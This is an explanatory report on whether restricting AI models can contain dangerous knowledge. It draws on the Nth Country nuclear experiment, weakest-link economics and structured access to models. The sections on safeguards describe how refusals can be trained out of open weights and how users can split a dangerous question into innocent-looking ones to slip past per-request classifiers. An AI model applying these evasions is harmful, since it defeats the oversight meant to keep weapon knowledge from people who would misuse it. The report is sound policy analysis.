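# Whether restricting AI models can contain dangerous knowledge when one unrestricted model is enough to work it out again

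## Why one unrestricted model could undo the containment of dangerous knowledge

Governments and researchers keep some technical knowledge secret because they expect others would use it to kill people. Nuclear weapon design is the best-known case, and methods for making dangerous viruses are a more recent one. Most secrecy measures control documents and the people who have read them. States classify reports, vet staff and prosecute leakers, and scientists may leave a step out of a published method. These measures contain the knowledge only if people without the documents don't already have it and can't easily get it elsewhere.

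Suppressing a dangerous result, or never publishing it, does not contain it if an outsider can rederive it, meaning work it out again from knowledge that is still public. People with enough training and time have always been able to do this. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that reasons well enough could do it for anyone who asks. One response is to restrict AI systems so that they refuse such requests and their developers can watch for people who make them. But someone refused by one system can try another. If even one equally capable system is unrestricted, the refusals of all the others may protect very little.

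### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, began an experiment to find out whether a few physicists without access to secrets could work out a credible weapon design (National Security Archive, 2025). Four countries had tested the bomb by then, and American officials used the term "Nth country problem" to mean that some unknown number of others would follow.

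The Nth Country Experiment began in May 1964 with two men who had new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, working half-time. Robert Selden joined them full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes biographical and security notes in which Dobson says he had never taken a course in nuclear physics and Selden says he had taken one, for a semester.

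The three could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments using only open techniques. They could not talk to weapon designers about the work. They communicated with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have given something away (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). The exercise tested only design, so they were to assume that a workshop could make any material into any shape, and the laboratory left out the production of nuclear material.

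The work took about three person-years over two and a half years. The physicists chose the harder of the two designs the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. In April 1967, the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test.

The quality of the design is still disputed. A State Department notice announcing a briefing called it "workable", and Dobson and colleagues state that the experiment was successful. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design for Frank's summary were less convinced. The laboratory's own calculations, which used computer codes that the three did not have, disagreed with their figures, and the reviewers wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) emphasized that remark in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He argued that the experiment gives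 no good ground for saying that nuclear weapons are easy to design, since the only evidence of success he could find was a comment, which Dobson remembered decades later, that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein himself guessed a few kilotons at most. He wrote before the Archive published the 1969 report, which does claim success, but the censors removed nearly everything in it that would explain what success meant. A fair reading is that three good physicists reached a design that professionals took seriously, and that nobody outside the classified world can say how well it would have worked.

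The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage over the wartime Manhattan Project scientists that classification could not have removed. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes 1945 testimony by General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, that the big secret was that the thing went off. Someone who knows that an answer exists knows that the search is worth the effort, and often roughly where to look. The physicists also had two decades of open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of what they read, although every item on it was unclassified, which suggests that even a list of public works can help someone work out a secret.

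American law also covered the physicists. Anything they worked out about weapon design was "born classified", meaning secret from the moment they wrote it down, so the laboratory gave them security clearances and had them work inside its fence. The state controlled the people doing the reasoning as well as their papers, which is feasible with three people. Restricting AI models is an attempt at the same kind of control over a reasoner that many people can use at once.

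The precedent's limits also carry over to AI models. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory's selection was strict and these three were in the top quartile of American physics doctorates. He also doubted the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, since understanding is harder to pass on than blueprints. A weapon also requires much more than a design. One appendix to the summary lists plutonium production as the major expense, and the plant was estimated to cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run it. Burr and the National Security Archive both regard access to such material as the main remaining barrier to new nuclear powers. Losing control of the design knowledge therefore did less damage than it might have. The case for containing knowledge is strongest where there is no comparable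 material barrier.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model here means a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. In training, the program makes predictions about a large amount of text or other data, and a procedure measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. After enough repetitions, the weights hold much of what was in the data, along with an ability to combine it. What the model learns is spread across all the weights, so a developer cannot simply delete one dangerous fact. The developer can leave that fact out of the training data, but this doesn't help if the model can work it out by reasoning.

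Developers therefore give models further training to refuse certain requests. They also filter the questions that come in and the answers that go out, keep records of use, and can suspend customers. The filters, records and suspensions work only if the model runs on machines the developer controls.

Customers of a closed-weight model send their questions to the developer's service and receive answers, but never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. They can then run the model on their own hardware, with no filter and no record, and train it further, including training it not to refuse. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

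A restricted model is one whose use someone limits so that it will not give dangerous results to people who should not have them. An unrestricted model is one that someone can use for any purpose, without anyone else being able to refuse requests, monitor use or withdraw access. A downloaded model that refuses dangerous requests is still unrestricted if its holder can remove the refusals. A model that a government trains for its own use is also unrestricted for that government. A closed-weight model with poor safeguards falls between the two, because a clever user may get a dangerous answer from it, but its developer can notice and fix the fault.

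Models have been able to propose dangerous substances for some years. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues used a model built for finding medicines to search for harmful molecules instead, and it proposed known chemical warfare agents along with many other molecules. They made none of these substances, so the study did not show which of them anyone could have produced.

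### The argument

With these terms the objection to restricting models can be set out in steps.

1. Some dangerous result can be reached by reasoning from public knowledge.
2. There is a level of ability, the rederivation threshold, above which a model can reach this result without being told it.
3. Anyone who uses an unrestricted model above the threshold can obtain the result.
4. If such a model exists, someone will obtain the result from it and will spread it or use it.
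5. So the result stays contained only under a universal restriction, meaning that every model above the threshold, anywhere, is a restricted model.

This argument assumes that a dangerous result can be worked out by reasoning from what people have already observed. Nobody can demonstrate this publicly for a truly dangerous case without publishing the result, but the consequences of the assumption are worth knowing whether or not it holds for a particular weapon. The assumption is also narrower than it looks, because no model, however capable, can use reasoning alone to supply a result that depends on a quantity nobody has measured or on a physical trial whose outcome theory does not settle.

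Nuclear history has examples of questions that theory could settle and others that needed a test. The Nth Country physicists thought their fission design was credible without a test, but wrote that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel was inert. Yet a few years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Some of the best-qualified people in the world could not tell from theory alone which of their conclusions were correct, and a model working from the same public knowledge would face the same difficulty. A model connected to a laboratory could make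 the missing measurements, but others can control the laboratory.

There is already good evidence that AI models can work out mathematical results that nobody has told them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Empirical research looks harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work, which comes close to directly testing whether models can rederive knowledge they haven't been given. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the results they produced. The study covered only two cases, however, and models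 have improved since.

Little can be inferred about weapons from either result, because a mathematical proof needs no materials or measurements and a machine can confirm that it is right. The behaviour of a pathogen or an explosive depends on facts about matter, some of them secret and some unknown, and there is no equivalent of Lean to check predictions about it. The results do support the general idea behind the threshold, which is that a model can arrive at a correct result that was in none of its training material, but they don't show where the threshold lies for any given weapon.

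A user who can obtain dangerous knowledge from an unrestricted model may still fail to do so, and this possibility usually gets too little attention. The user has to want the result, know enough to ask for it, and recognise a right answer among wrong ones. Dobson and Selden remarked that much of their problem lay in finding the right questions, and their reviewers thought their confidence in the yield was unjustified. A layman, without their years of study, would be worse placed to judge a persuasive document from a model. A more able model would reduce these difficulties by suggesting the questions and checking its own work. Still, the ability a model needs to produce a result may be well below the ability it needs before an untrained person can get a usable one from it.

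The risk also depends on who has the unrestricted model. If only one government laboratory has it, a few hundred people can use it, but if it is free to download, anyone with suitable hardware can. Someone is much more likely to pass on the dangerous knowledge if the model is free to download, though someone at the laboratory could also do so.

Someone who uses a dangerous result in secret may do terrible harm once, but the result can still stay secret. Publishing it ends containment permanently, because nobody then needs a model to work it out. The argument therefore requires only one person to publish, and that person may mean no harm. They could be a researcher who thinks openness is safer.

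If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it gives only a necessary condition for containment. Even if every model were restricted, people could still work out dangerous knowledge themselves, as three did at Livermore. Doing so would again take talent and years, as it did before these models existed, but secrecy was not perfect then either.

### Nielsen's version and the vulnerable world hypothesis

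*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which Nielsen means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Such systems could run experiments, so his version also covers results that need new measurements. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI for help with a pandemic virus. The natural reply is that developers will align their systems, that is, make them behave as intended, and that an aligned system will refuse.

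He argues that deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and he sees no way people could have had those benefits without the weapons. A system built to find useful truths will therefore also find closely related dangerous ones. People disagree about where to draw the line between them, and militaries, many open-source groups and people who value truth above caution will not accept a sanitised system. He also thinks the demand for dangerous results is real. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1990s and attacked people with sarin, a nerve gas.

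He therefore argues that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a simpler goal than building guardrails. Builders can check a system's progress towards understanding against the world itself, while guardrails have to be added and rest on social agreement, which is vague and keeps shifting. He concludes that it is "intrinsically far easier to build unrestricted systems than aligned ones". In the 2026 essay he applies the point to models that design biological molecules and viruses. Whatever safety measures are possible in principle, he expects many organisations to build versions with fewer or none, some for respectable reasons. A company developing gene therapies, for example, needs to design viruses that infect human cells and escape the immune system, which is exactly the ability a cautious developer would want to leave out. He calls the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems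 an oxymoron.

The asymmetry holds between two builders who can both train a model above the threshold, since the one who skips the safeguards has less work to do. That doesn't make unrestricted models easy to build, because most of the work lies in reaching the threshold, and both builders have to do it. The saving is also smaller than the contrast between "truth" and "guardrails" suggests. Nielsen himself points out that the techniques that make a model refuse are largely the ones that make it do what its customers want. A builder who dropped them all would have a poor tool, and one who dropped only the refusals would save only the work on refusals. Nielsen has therefore shown that builders able to reach the threshold will not all choose to restrict their models, which is enough for the argument above if there are many such builders but a weaker point if there are only three.

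In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that if safety depends on making systems safe, this must be done "for all ASI systems, ever", which seemed to him to require an all-seeing surveillance regime. Even if the first developer succeeded completely, he argued, its ideas would still reach others, who would build systems to their own standard of safety or make mistakes. He does not recommend a universal restriction. His later essays look instead to defences outside the models, much as cities deal with fire through building codes rather than by changing matches.

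All three texts draw on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in a 2019 paper of that name. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have little capacity to stop individuals before they act, the world has little capacity to govern itself where states' interests conflict, and human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy a great deal if they could. Nielsen uses a more specific idea, a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that almost anyone could make and deploy cheaply and easily, and that could end humanity or kill more than nine people in ten. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but Nielsen fears that ASI would find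 in a few years one that might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never been found.

Nielsen acknowledges that whether one exists is largely a matter of intuition at present. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks the hypothesis extremely unlikely. Neither could prove the other wrong. By 2026 Nielsen had come to prefer asking how vulnerable the world is to asking whether the hypothesis is true or false. He places the answer on a spectrum and thinks it shifts as technology and institutions change.

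The argument about unrestricted models does not depend on the hypothesis, because its premises hold for a result that could kill thousands as well as for one that could end civilisation. But the size of the harm decides how good a restriction has to be. If releasing one recipe once would end civilisation, a restriction that covers nearly every model has failed. If one release would cause a disaster that a society can survive and learn from, it matters how many people obtain the result and how soon.

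## The logic of a weakest link, and where it stops applying

If one unrestricted model can end containment, containment is a collective task whose result depends on whoever does least. Economists call this a weakest-link problem and have studied how people behave in such tasks for more than forty years. Some of their findings are more encouraging than the name suggests.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

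Economists call something a public good if everyone in a group benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. They used to assume that the amount available was simply the sum of what the members provided. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n members and X is the amount that all of them get, the three rules are:

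- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three rules. The sum rule applies if safety depends on the strength of a single wall that everyone helped to build. The best-shot rule applies if there are several walls and only the highest matters. The weakest-link rule applies if one wall varies in height and attackers can cross it at its lowest point.

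Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The rising sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so nobody benefits from building higher than the least careful neighbour.

Suppose each x measures how tightly one holder restricts a model capable of working out the dangerous result again. Containment then follows the weakest-link rule, because it is only as strong as the loosest restriction. For someone trying to get the result, the best-shot rule applies, because they need only the most permissive of these models.

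Under the sum rule, members are tempted to free ride, or leave the work to others. Free riding doesn't benefit an islander on Anarchia, because if he skimps on his dike, he floods his own land too. Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal amount by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed the theory's predictions.

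Parties who all want tight restrictions can still get stuck with loose ones, because nobody gains by tightening alone. In Varian's version of the weakest-link problem, party i values success at v, pays c for each unit of effort, and chooses x to maximise v·P(min(x₁, …, xₙ)) − c·x, where P is the chance of success. Effort above the lowest contribution costs money without improving that chance, so each party matches the lowest of the others, up to the level it would choose if its own effort decided the result. Any common level from zero up to the one preferred by the party with the least to gain per unit of cost is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

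Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of these equilibria. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, say that experimental evidence has not supported this. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments are probably compatible with that evidence, because their subjects moved one after another. Varian shows that when the second party can see what the first has done, only the best equilibrium remains. Developers who can check each other's restrictions are therefore much better placed than developers who have to guess.

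Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, if their costs differ. The party with the highest cost determines the system's reliability, and that cost is likely to be higher in a larger group. If all the parties are identical, adding more doesn't change the effort they choose.

Brooks objects that the island doesn't fit the theory it made famous, because a worried islander can build a dike around his own land. On a square island split between two owners, one would build three sides and the other could add two, making five sides where a joint dike needs four. Separate protection costs more, but it doesn't depend on the neighbour. Similarly, a country can stock vaccines or control dangerous materials, and these measures help regardless of which models exist elsewhere. But they can't keep the knowledge itself secret once someone has published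 it.

### Why smallpox eradication succeeded

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link task that succeeded worldwide. A disease dies out in a country when so many people are immune that each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. If an infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, the critical share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, with an R₀ of about 6, that is roughly 83%. The economist Scott Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives the condition for eradication as min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p_c, where p₁ to p_N are the immunised shares in N countries and p_c is the critical share. A country below that share can reinfect the others. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

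*Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) puts the international funding for smallpox eradication at about $100 million over ten years and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, a ratio of roughly 450 to 1. The United States saved about $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating, so it would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill. India gained about as much, mostly from avoided infections, at an extra cost of about $17 million. India and many other poor countries had already tried to eliminate smallpox and failed for lack of technical and managerial skill. They needed help more than persuasion, and rich countries had good reason to provide it.

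The tools for fighting smallpox were cheap, and the disease was easy to see. D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, gives much of the credit to a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a two-pronged needle that anyone could learn to use in 15 minutes (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). Smallpox causes a distinctive rash, so in Indonesia a worker could show schoolchildren a picture of it, and they would name the houses that had cases. In India, where official reports arrived too late, 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually every house.

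Even so, the World Health Assembly approved the programme's budget in 1966 by only two votes. Four earlier campaigns against other diseases had failed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that this one very nearly failed too, because governments were slow to pay for it even though, in theory, they had no reason to free ride.

A universal restriction on AI models would lack most of these advantages. Nobody made money from smallpox, as companies can from AI models. Smallpox victims were visible, while copied model weights on a private disk look like any other large file. Vaccinators could also miss some people, since 83% immunity to polio in a population protects the rest, whereas a restriction on AI models fails if it misses one downloadable model.

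The smallpox campaign also ended. After the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977, countries could stop vaccinating, and the savings made the campaign a bargain. Restrictions on models would have to continue for as long as anyone could train another one. This is more like the situation of a country that has eliminated a disease at home and must keep vaccinating indefinitely, which Barrett notes may be a poor investment even where eradication is a good one.

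### How often one of many will fail

Suppose n developers each hold a model above the threshold, and each has a chance p of failing in any year. A developer fails if an unrestricted copy of its model gets out, or if someone obtains the dangerous result and publishes it. If failures are independent, the chance that no developer fails in a year is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Over t years, that chance is 1−(1−p)ⁿᵗ.

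If ten developers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 40% in the first year and over 99% within ten years. The table gives the ten-year chance for other cases. Nobody has measured the yearly chance, p, so these figures only show how quickly small risks add up.

| Developers | p = 5% a year | p = 1% a year | p = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
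| 3 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 30 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

To keep the risk of any failure among ten developers below 10% over ten years, each developer's yearly risk, p, has to be about 0.1%, or one failure in roughly a thousand years. Experience could not confirm a rate that low in time to be useful. If the yearly risk were 1%, ten times too high, the ten developers would still have a 37% chance of going ten years without a failure.

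Assuming that failures are independent makes these figures too pessimistic for a given p. If all ten developers relied on one safeguard that held or failed for everyone at once, a 5% yearly risk for each would be a 5% yearly risk for the group. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the group's yearly risk would be about 25%. The average number of failures is the same in all these cases, but correlated failures are more likely to fall in the same year, which leaves more years with no failure at all.

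Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% for all ten developers, it averages about 5%, but the ten-year risk is 55%, compared with 99% if p were known to be 5%. None of this helps if one failure causes another, as when a thief uses what he learned at one company to break into the next, because that raises p. Also, when a shared safeguard fails, users get ten unrestricted models at once.

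The odds of containment are so poor because the failures are permanent. If developers could repair every failure within a month and undo its effects, ten developers, each with a 5% annual chance of failure, would have a failure in progress only about 4% of the time. A flaw in a closed-weight model's safeguards can be temporary in this way, but repairing the model doesn't remove a result that someone has already published.

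### When well-meaning people disagree

A link can also fail deliberately. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, a magazine, then rederived the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the help it might give to other countries. They published only the mechanism, which is much less than a tested weapon.

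Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody. In their model, an action such as publishing has an unknown true value V. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. If V is negative, each person has some chance p of wrongly thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of them acts is again 1−(1−p)ᴺ.

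If V is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person would act wrongly about 16% of the time. Although nobody in the model is selfish, careless or biased, the chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

A rational person who knew about the curse would ask for stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a vote, a law or an existing institution. They admit that national laws may only shift the problem from individuals to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. For AI models,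 that would be the country most convinced that open weights do more good than harm.

The curse is weaker if people's errors are correlated, as they may be among researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other. It also does no damage when the action is good, because then it helps that someone goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history. Their argument is strongest when a mistake is irreversible, as it is when someone publishes a dangerous result.

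### Two games

So far, we have assumed that everyone wants containment. Whether they would restrict their models depends mostly on what they expect others to do. Brooks illustrates this with a small payoff table from an economics textbook. Two parties each choose whether to contribute, which here means restricting their models. Restricting subtracts 1 from a party's payoff, and each party receives a benefit of 2 only if both restrict. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the party choosing the row.

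| | Other restricts | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other party restricts, restricting is the better choice because it yields 1 instead of 0. If the other doesn't, restricting is a waste and yields −1. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and each party needs assurance that the other will restrict. A party that thinks the other will restrict with probability q expects 2q − 1 from restricting, so it should restrict if q is above one half. With ten parties and a benefit that depends on all of them restricting, it would need to be about 93% sure of each of the other nine, assuming that they decide independently.

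Now suppose that an unrestricted model also gives its holder power over any rival who lacks one. The holder gains 2 and the rival loses 2, and the two effects cancel out if both have such a model.

| | Other restricts | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| Does not | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each party now does better by not restricting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance does not help, because a party certain that its rival will restrict still does better by not restricting.

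Profit can have a different effect from power, because it needn't come at a rival's expense. If an unrestricted model earned its holder 1.5 regardless of what the other party did, each party would get 1.5 when neither restricted, compared with 1 when both did. They would have nothing to negotiate about, and any harm beyond what they themselves suffer would fall on other people. If the model earned its holder only 0.5, the first game would keep its cooperative solution. Containment by mutual assurance is therefore compatible with temptations that don't exceed what each party gains from containment.

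In the cases that matter most, restricting AI models looks more like the second game, or the variant with profit, because the abilities that make an unrestricted model dangerous are often valuable to its holder. The company in Nielsen's example, for instance, needs to design viruses for gene therapy. Governments will differ in how much they value military advantage, and some may fear the danger more than they want the power. But the coordination game describes AI restriction well only for models whose lack of restrictions is worth little to anyone except people who intend harm.

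The difference determines what kind of agreement could work. Barrett points out that in a coordination game each country needs only to know that the others will eliminate a disease, while a prisoner's dilemma requires a third party that can enforce the agreement, which the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot do. He also found that the last country's incentive to eliminate the disease can shrink as the others succeed, because it is then less likely to import infections. With AI, the last developer to hold out against a restriction could have even less reason to join, because it would be the only supplier of what all the others refuse to sell.

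### From an unrestricted model to harm

This report has so far applied the weakest-link rule to whether an unrestricted model exists. People mostly care about the harm that might follow, which requires someone to get access to the model, ask it a useful question, get a correct answer, believe it and carry it out.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the argument. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a dangerous result over some period. In the first row, anyone can download the model, and 80% of them manage to get it and run it. In the second, one organisation has the only copy, and 1% can get access to it. The next three columns give the chances of asking well, getting a correct answer and believing it, each for people who completed the previous step.

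| Case | Reach | Ask | Correct | Believe | Carry out | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| One organisation holds it | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.06 | 6% |
| One organisation holds a more capable model | 1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 0.36 | 31% |
| Anyone can download it, but the weapon needs a large plant | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.005% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

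By strict weakest-link logic, all four rows are the same failure, since each includes an unrestricted model above the threshold. But the chance of harm ranges from 0.5% to 99%. In this example, restricting access to the model greatly reduces that chance, and so does a material barrier like the one that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The third row is less reassuring because a better model helps its user through three of the steps at once.

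Multiplying the percentages underestimates the overall chance if they are averages over everybody and the same people tend to succeed at each step. A trained biologist is more likely than most people to ask good questions, spot a wrong answer and have the skill to act on a right one. In the extreme case, everyone who could carry out the plan would also get through all the earlier steps. The overall chance per person in the first row would then be 5% instead of the 0.5% that multiplication gives.

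The last step is the hardest to quantify. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, describes as one of its field's "myths" the idea that amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It quotes predictions from the previous decade that nearly anybody might soon create new organisms in a garage. The paper is a reason to doubt such claims, but it predates AI models that can advise an amateur in the lab.

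Economists have a name for tasks in which the weakest member matters most but not exclusively. In a "weaker-link" task, as Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, explains, contributions above the lowest still help, but they help less and less the further they exceed it. The economist Richard Cornes proposed a general formula in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley develop it:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

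The β terms are weights, and ρ sets how far strong contributions can make up for weak ones. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Suppose there are ten developers with equal weights of one tenth. Nine restrict their models fully (x = 1) and one barely does (x = 0.1). Protection is then 0.91 at ρ = 1, 0.53 at ρ = −1 and 0.16 at ρ = −5, compared with 0.1 under the strict rule. At ρ = −1, a little extra effort by the weakest developer adds a hundred times as much protection as the same effort by any of the others. Even a moderate version of the problem is therefore a reason to concentrate on the worst safeguards.

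When ρ is negative and one contribution is exactly zero, the formula gives X = 0, just as the strict rule does. The dispute is therefore over what x measures. If x measures only whether a model refuses, a downloadable model that refuses nothing scores zero and containment has failed. If x measures every obstacle between that model and a disaster, the model scores above zero wherever reaching it takes resources or acting on its answer takes skill and materials. The strict argument therefore holds for harms that face almost no obstacles once the model has answered.

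Keeping a result secret is one such case, since a single publication ends it. Harmful software is another, because the model's answer may itself be the working weapon. Some biological agents could be a third. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of automated laboratories, observes that small quantities limit most chemical accidents but may not limit the release of an organism that can copy itself. For a contagious pathogen, one person who completed every step could do nearly as much damage as a hundred, so a restriction that made success rarer could delay a disaster but would hardly reduce its size. Poisons and explosives are different because each attack takes its own material and work, so the damage grows with the number of people who can make them.

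## Restricting a model by controlling who can use it

In the invented figures above, a model that anyone could download led to harm 99% of the time, and the same model held by one organisation did so 6% of the time. Developers want the lower rate without giving up their customers, so they keep the weights private, sell only the model's answers, and decide who may ask for what.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane, of the University of Oxford, named the arrangement in which people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used structured access for models whose hacking abilities they thought too dangerous to sell without limits.

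### Lending a tool and keeping the plans

When Shevlane wrote, people who worried about risky AI research mostly discussed which parts of it to publish. He thought selective publication suited facts better than instructions. A country can reveal how many warheads it has and keep other facts secret. But when instructions have both good and bad uses, he argued, "there exists no sweet spot" where a reader knows enough for the good uses alone. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the code that produced text, because the text was often offensive. Users couldn't get the model to write anything until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

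A model's weights are both information, which anyone who has the file can copy, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them its weights. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that make DNA to order, which can screen their customers' orders.

He divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from altering the model or building their own version of it, because either would free them from the use controls.

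Shevlane's distinction is awkward to apply to dangerous knowledge because the tool's output is itself information. If a model works out a weapon design and sends it to a customer, the customer has the kind of instructions that nobody can divide into safe and unsafe parts. The developer can revoke access to the model but can't take back the design, so controls meant to stop customers from using the model to work out such knowledge again have to act before it sends the answer.

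### What each step prevents

Controlling who can use a model works only if the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, because anyone who holds the weights can get round all the other steps. Shevlane also considered ways to protect a model on the customer's own computer, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that any alteration ruins the model, but he called this "an uphill struggle".

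The developer then identifies its customers and sorts them into tiers, which keeps strangers away from the most dangerous functions and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. Developers can also sort uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, an early language model and Shevlane's main example, generally permitted keyword extraction and forbade spam, and OpenAI judged social media posts case by case. An identity check shows who a customer is, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend.

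The next step is screening, which stops an approved customer from getting a particular dangerous answer. The usual tool is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags the ones that look like misuse. Classifiers also flag harmless requests, particularly in fields where defenders and attackers ask the same questions.

Logging deals with a weakness in screening. A customer can divide a dangerous question into many innocent-looking ones, perhaps over several days, and a classifier that looks at one request at a time may pass all of them. With a record of past use, the developer can look for the pattern. This is especially important for rederivation, because someone may be able to work out a result step by step without asking any question that looks alarming. Businesses that handle confidential information dislike such records, however, so developers face pressure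 to log less.

Finally, the developer can withdraw a customer's access or remove an ability from the service. This limits the damage from a mistake at any earlier step. Developers usually have to release a model before they fully understand its risks, and being able to withdraw access or abilities lets them change their minds later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software that an attacker could use. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not handle them carefully.

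Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It used the simplest form of structured access, giving the model only to a list of chosen organisations. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain important software could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

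On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to its roughly 50 initial partners, which had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

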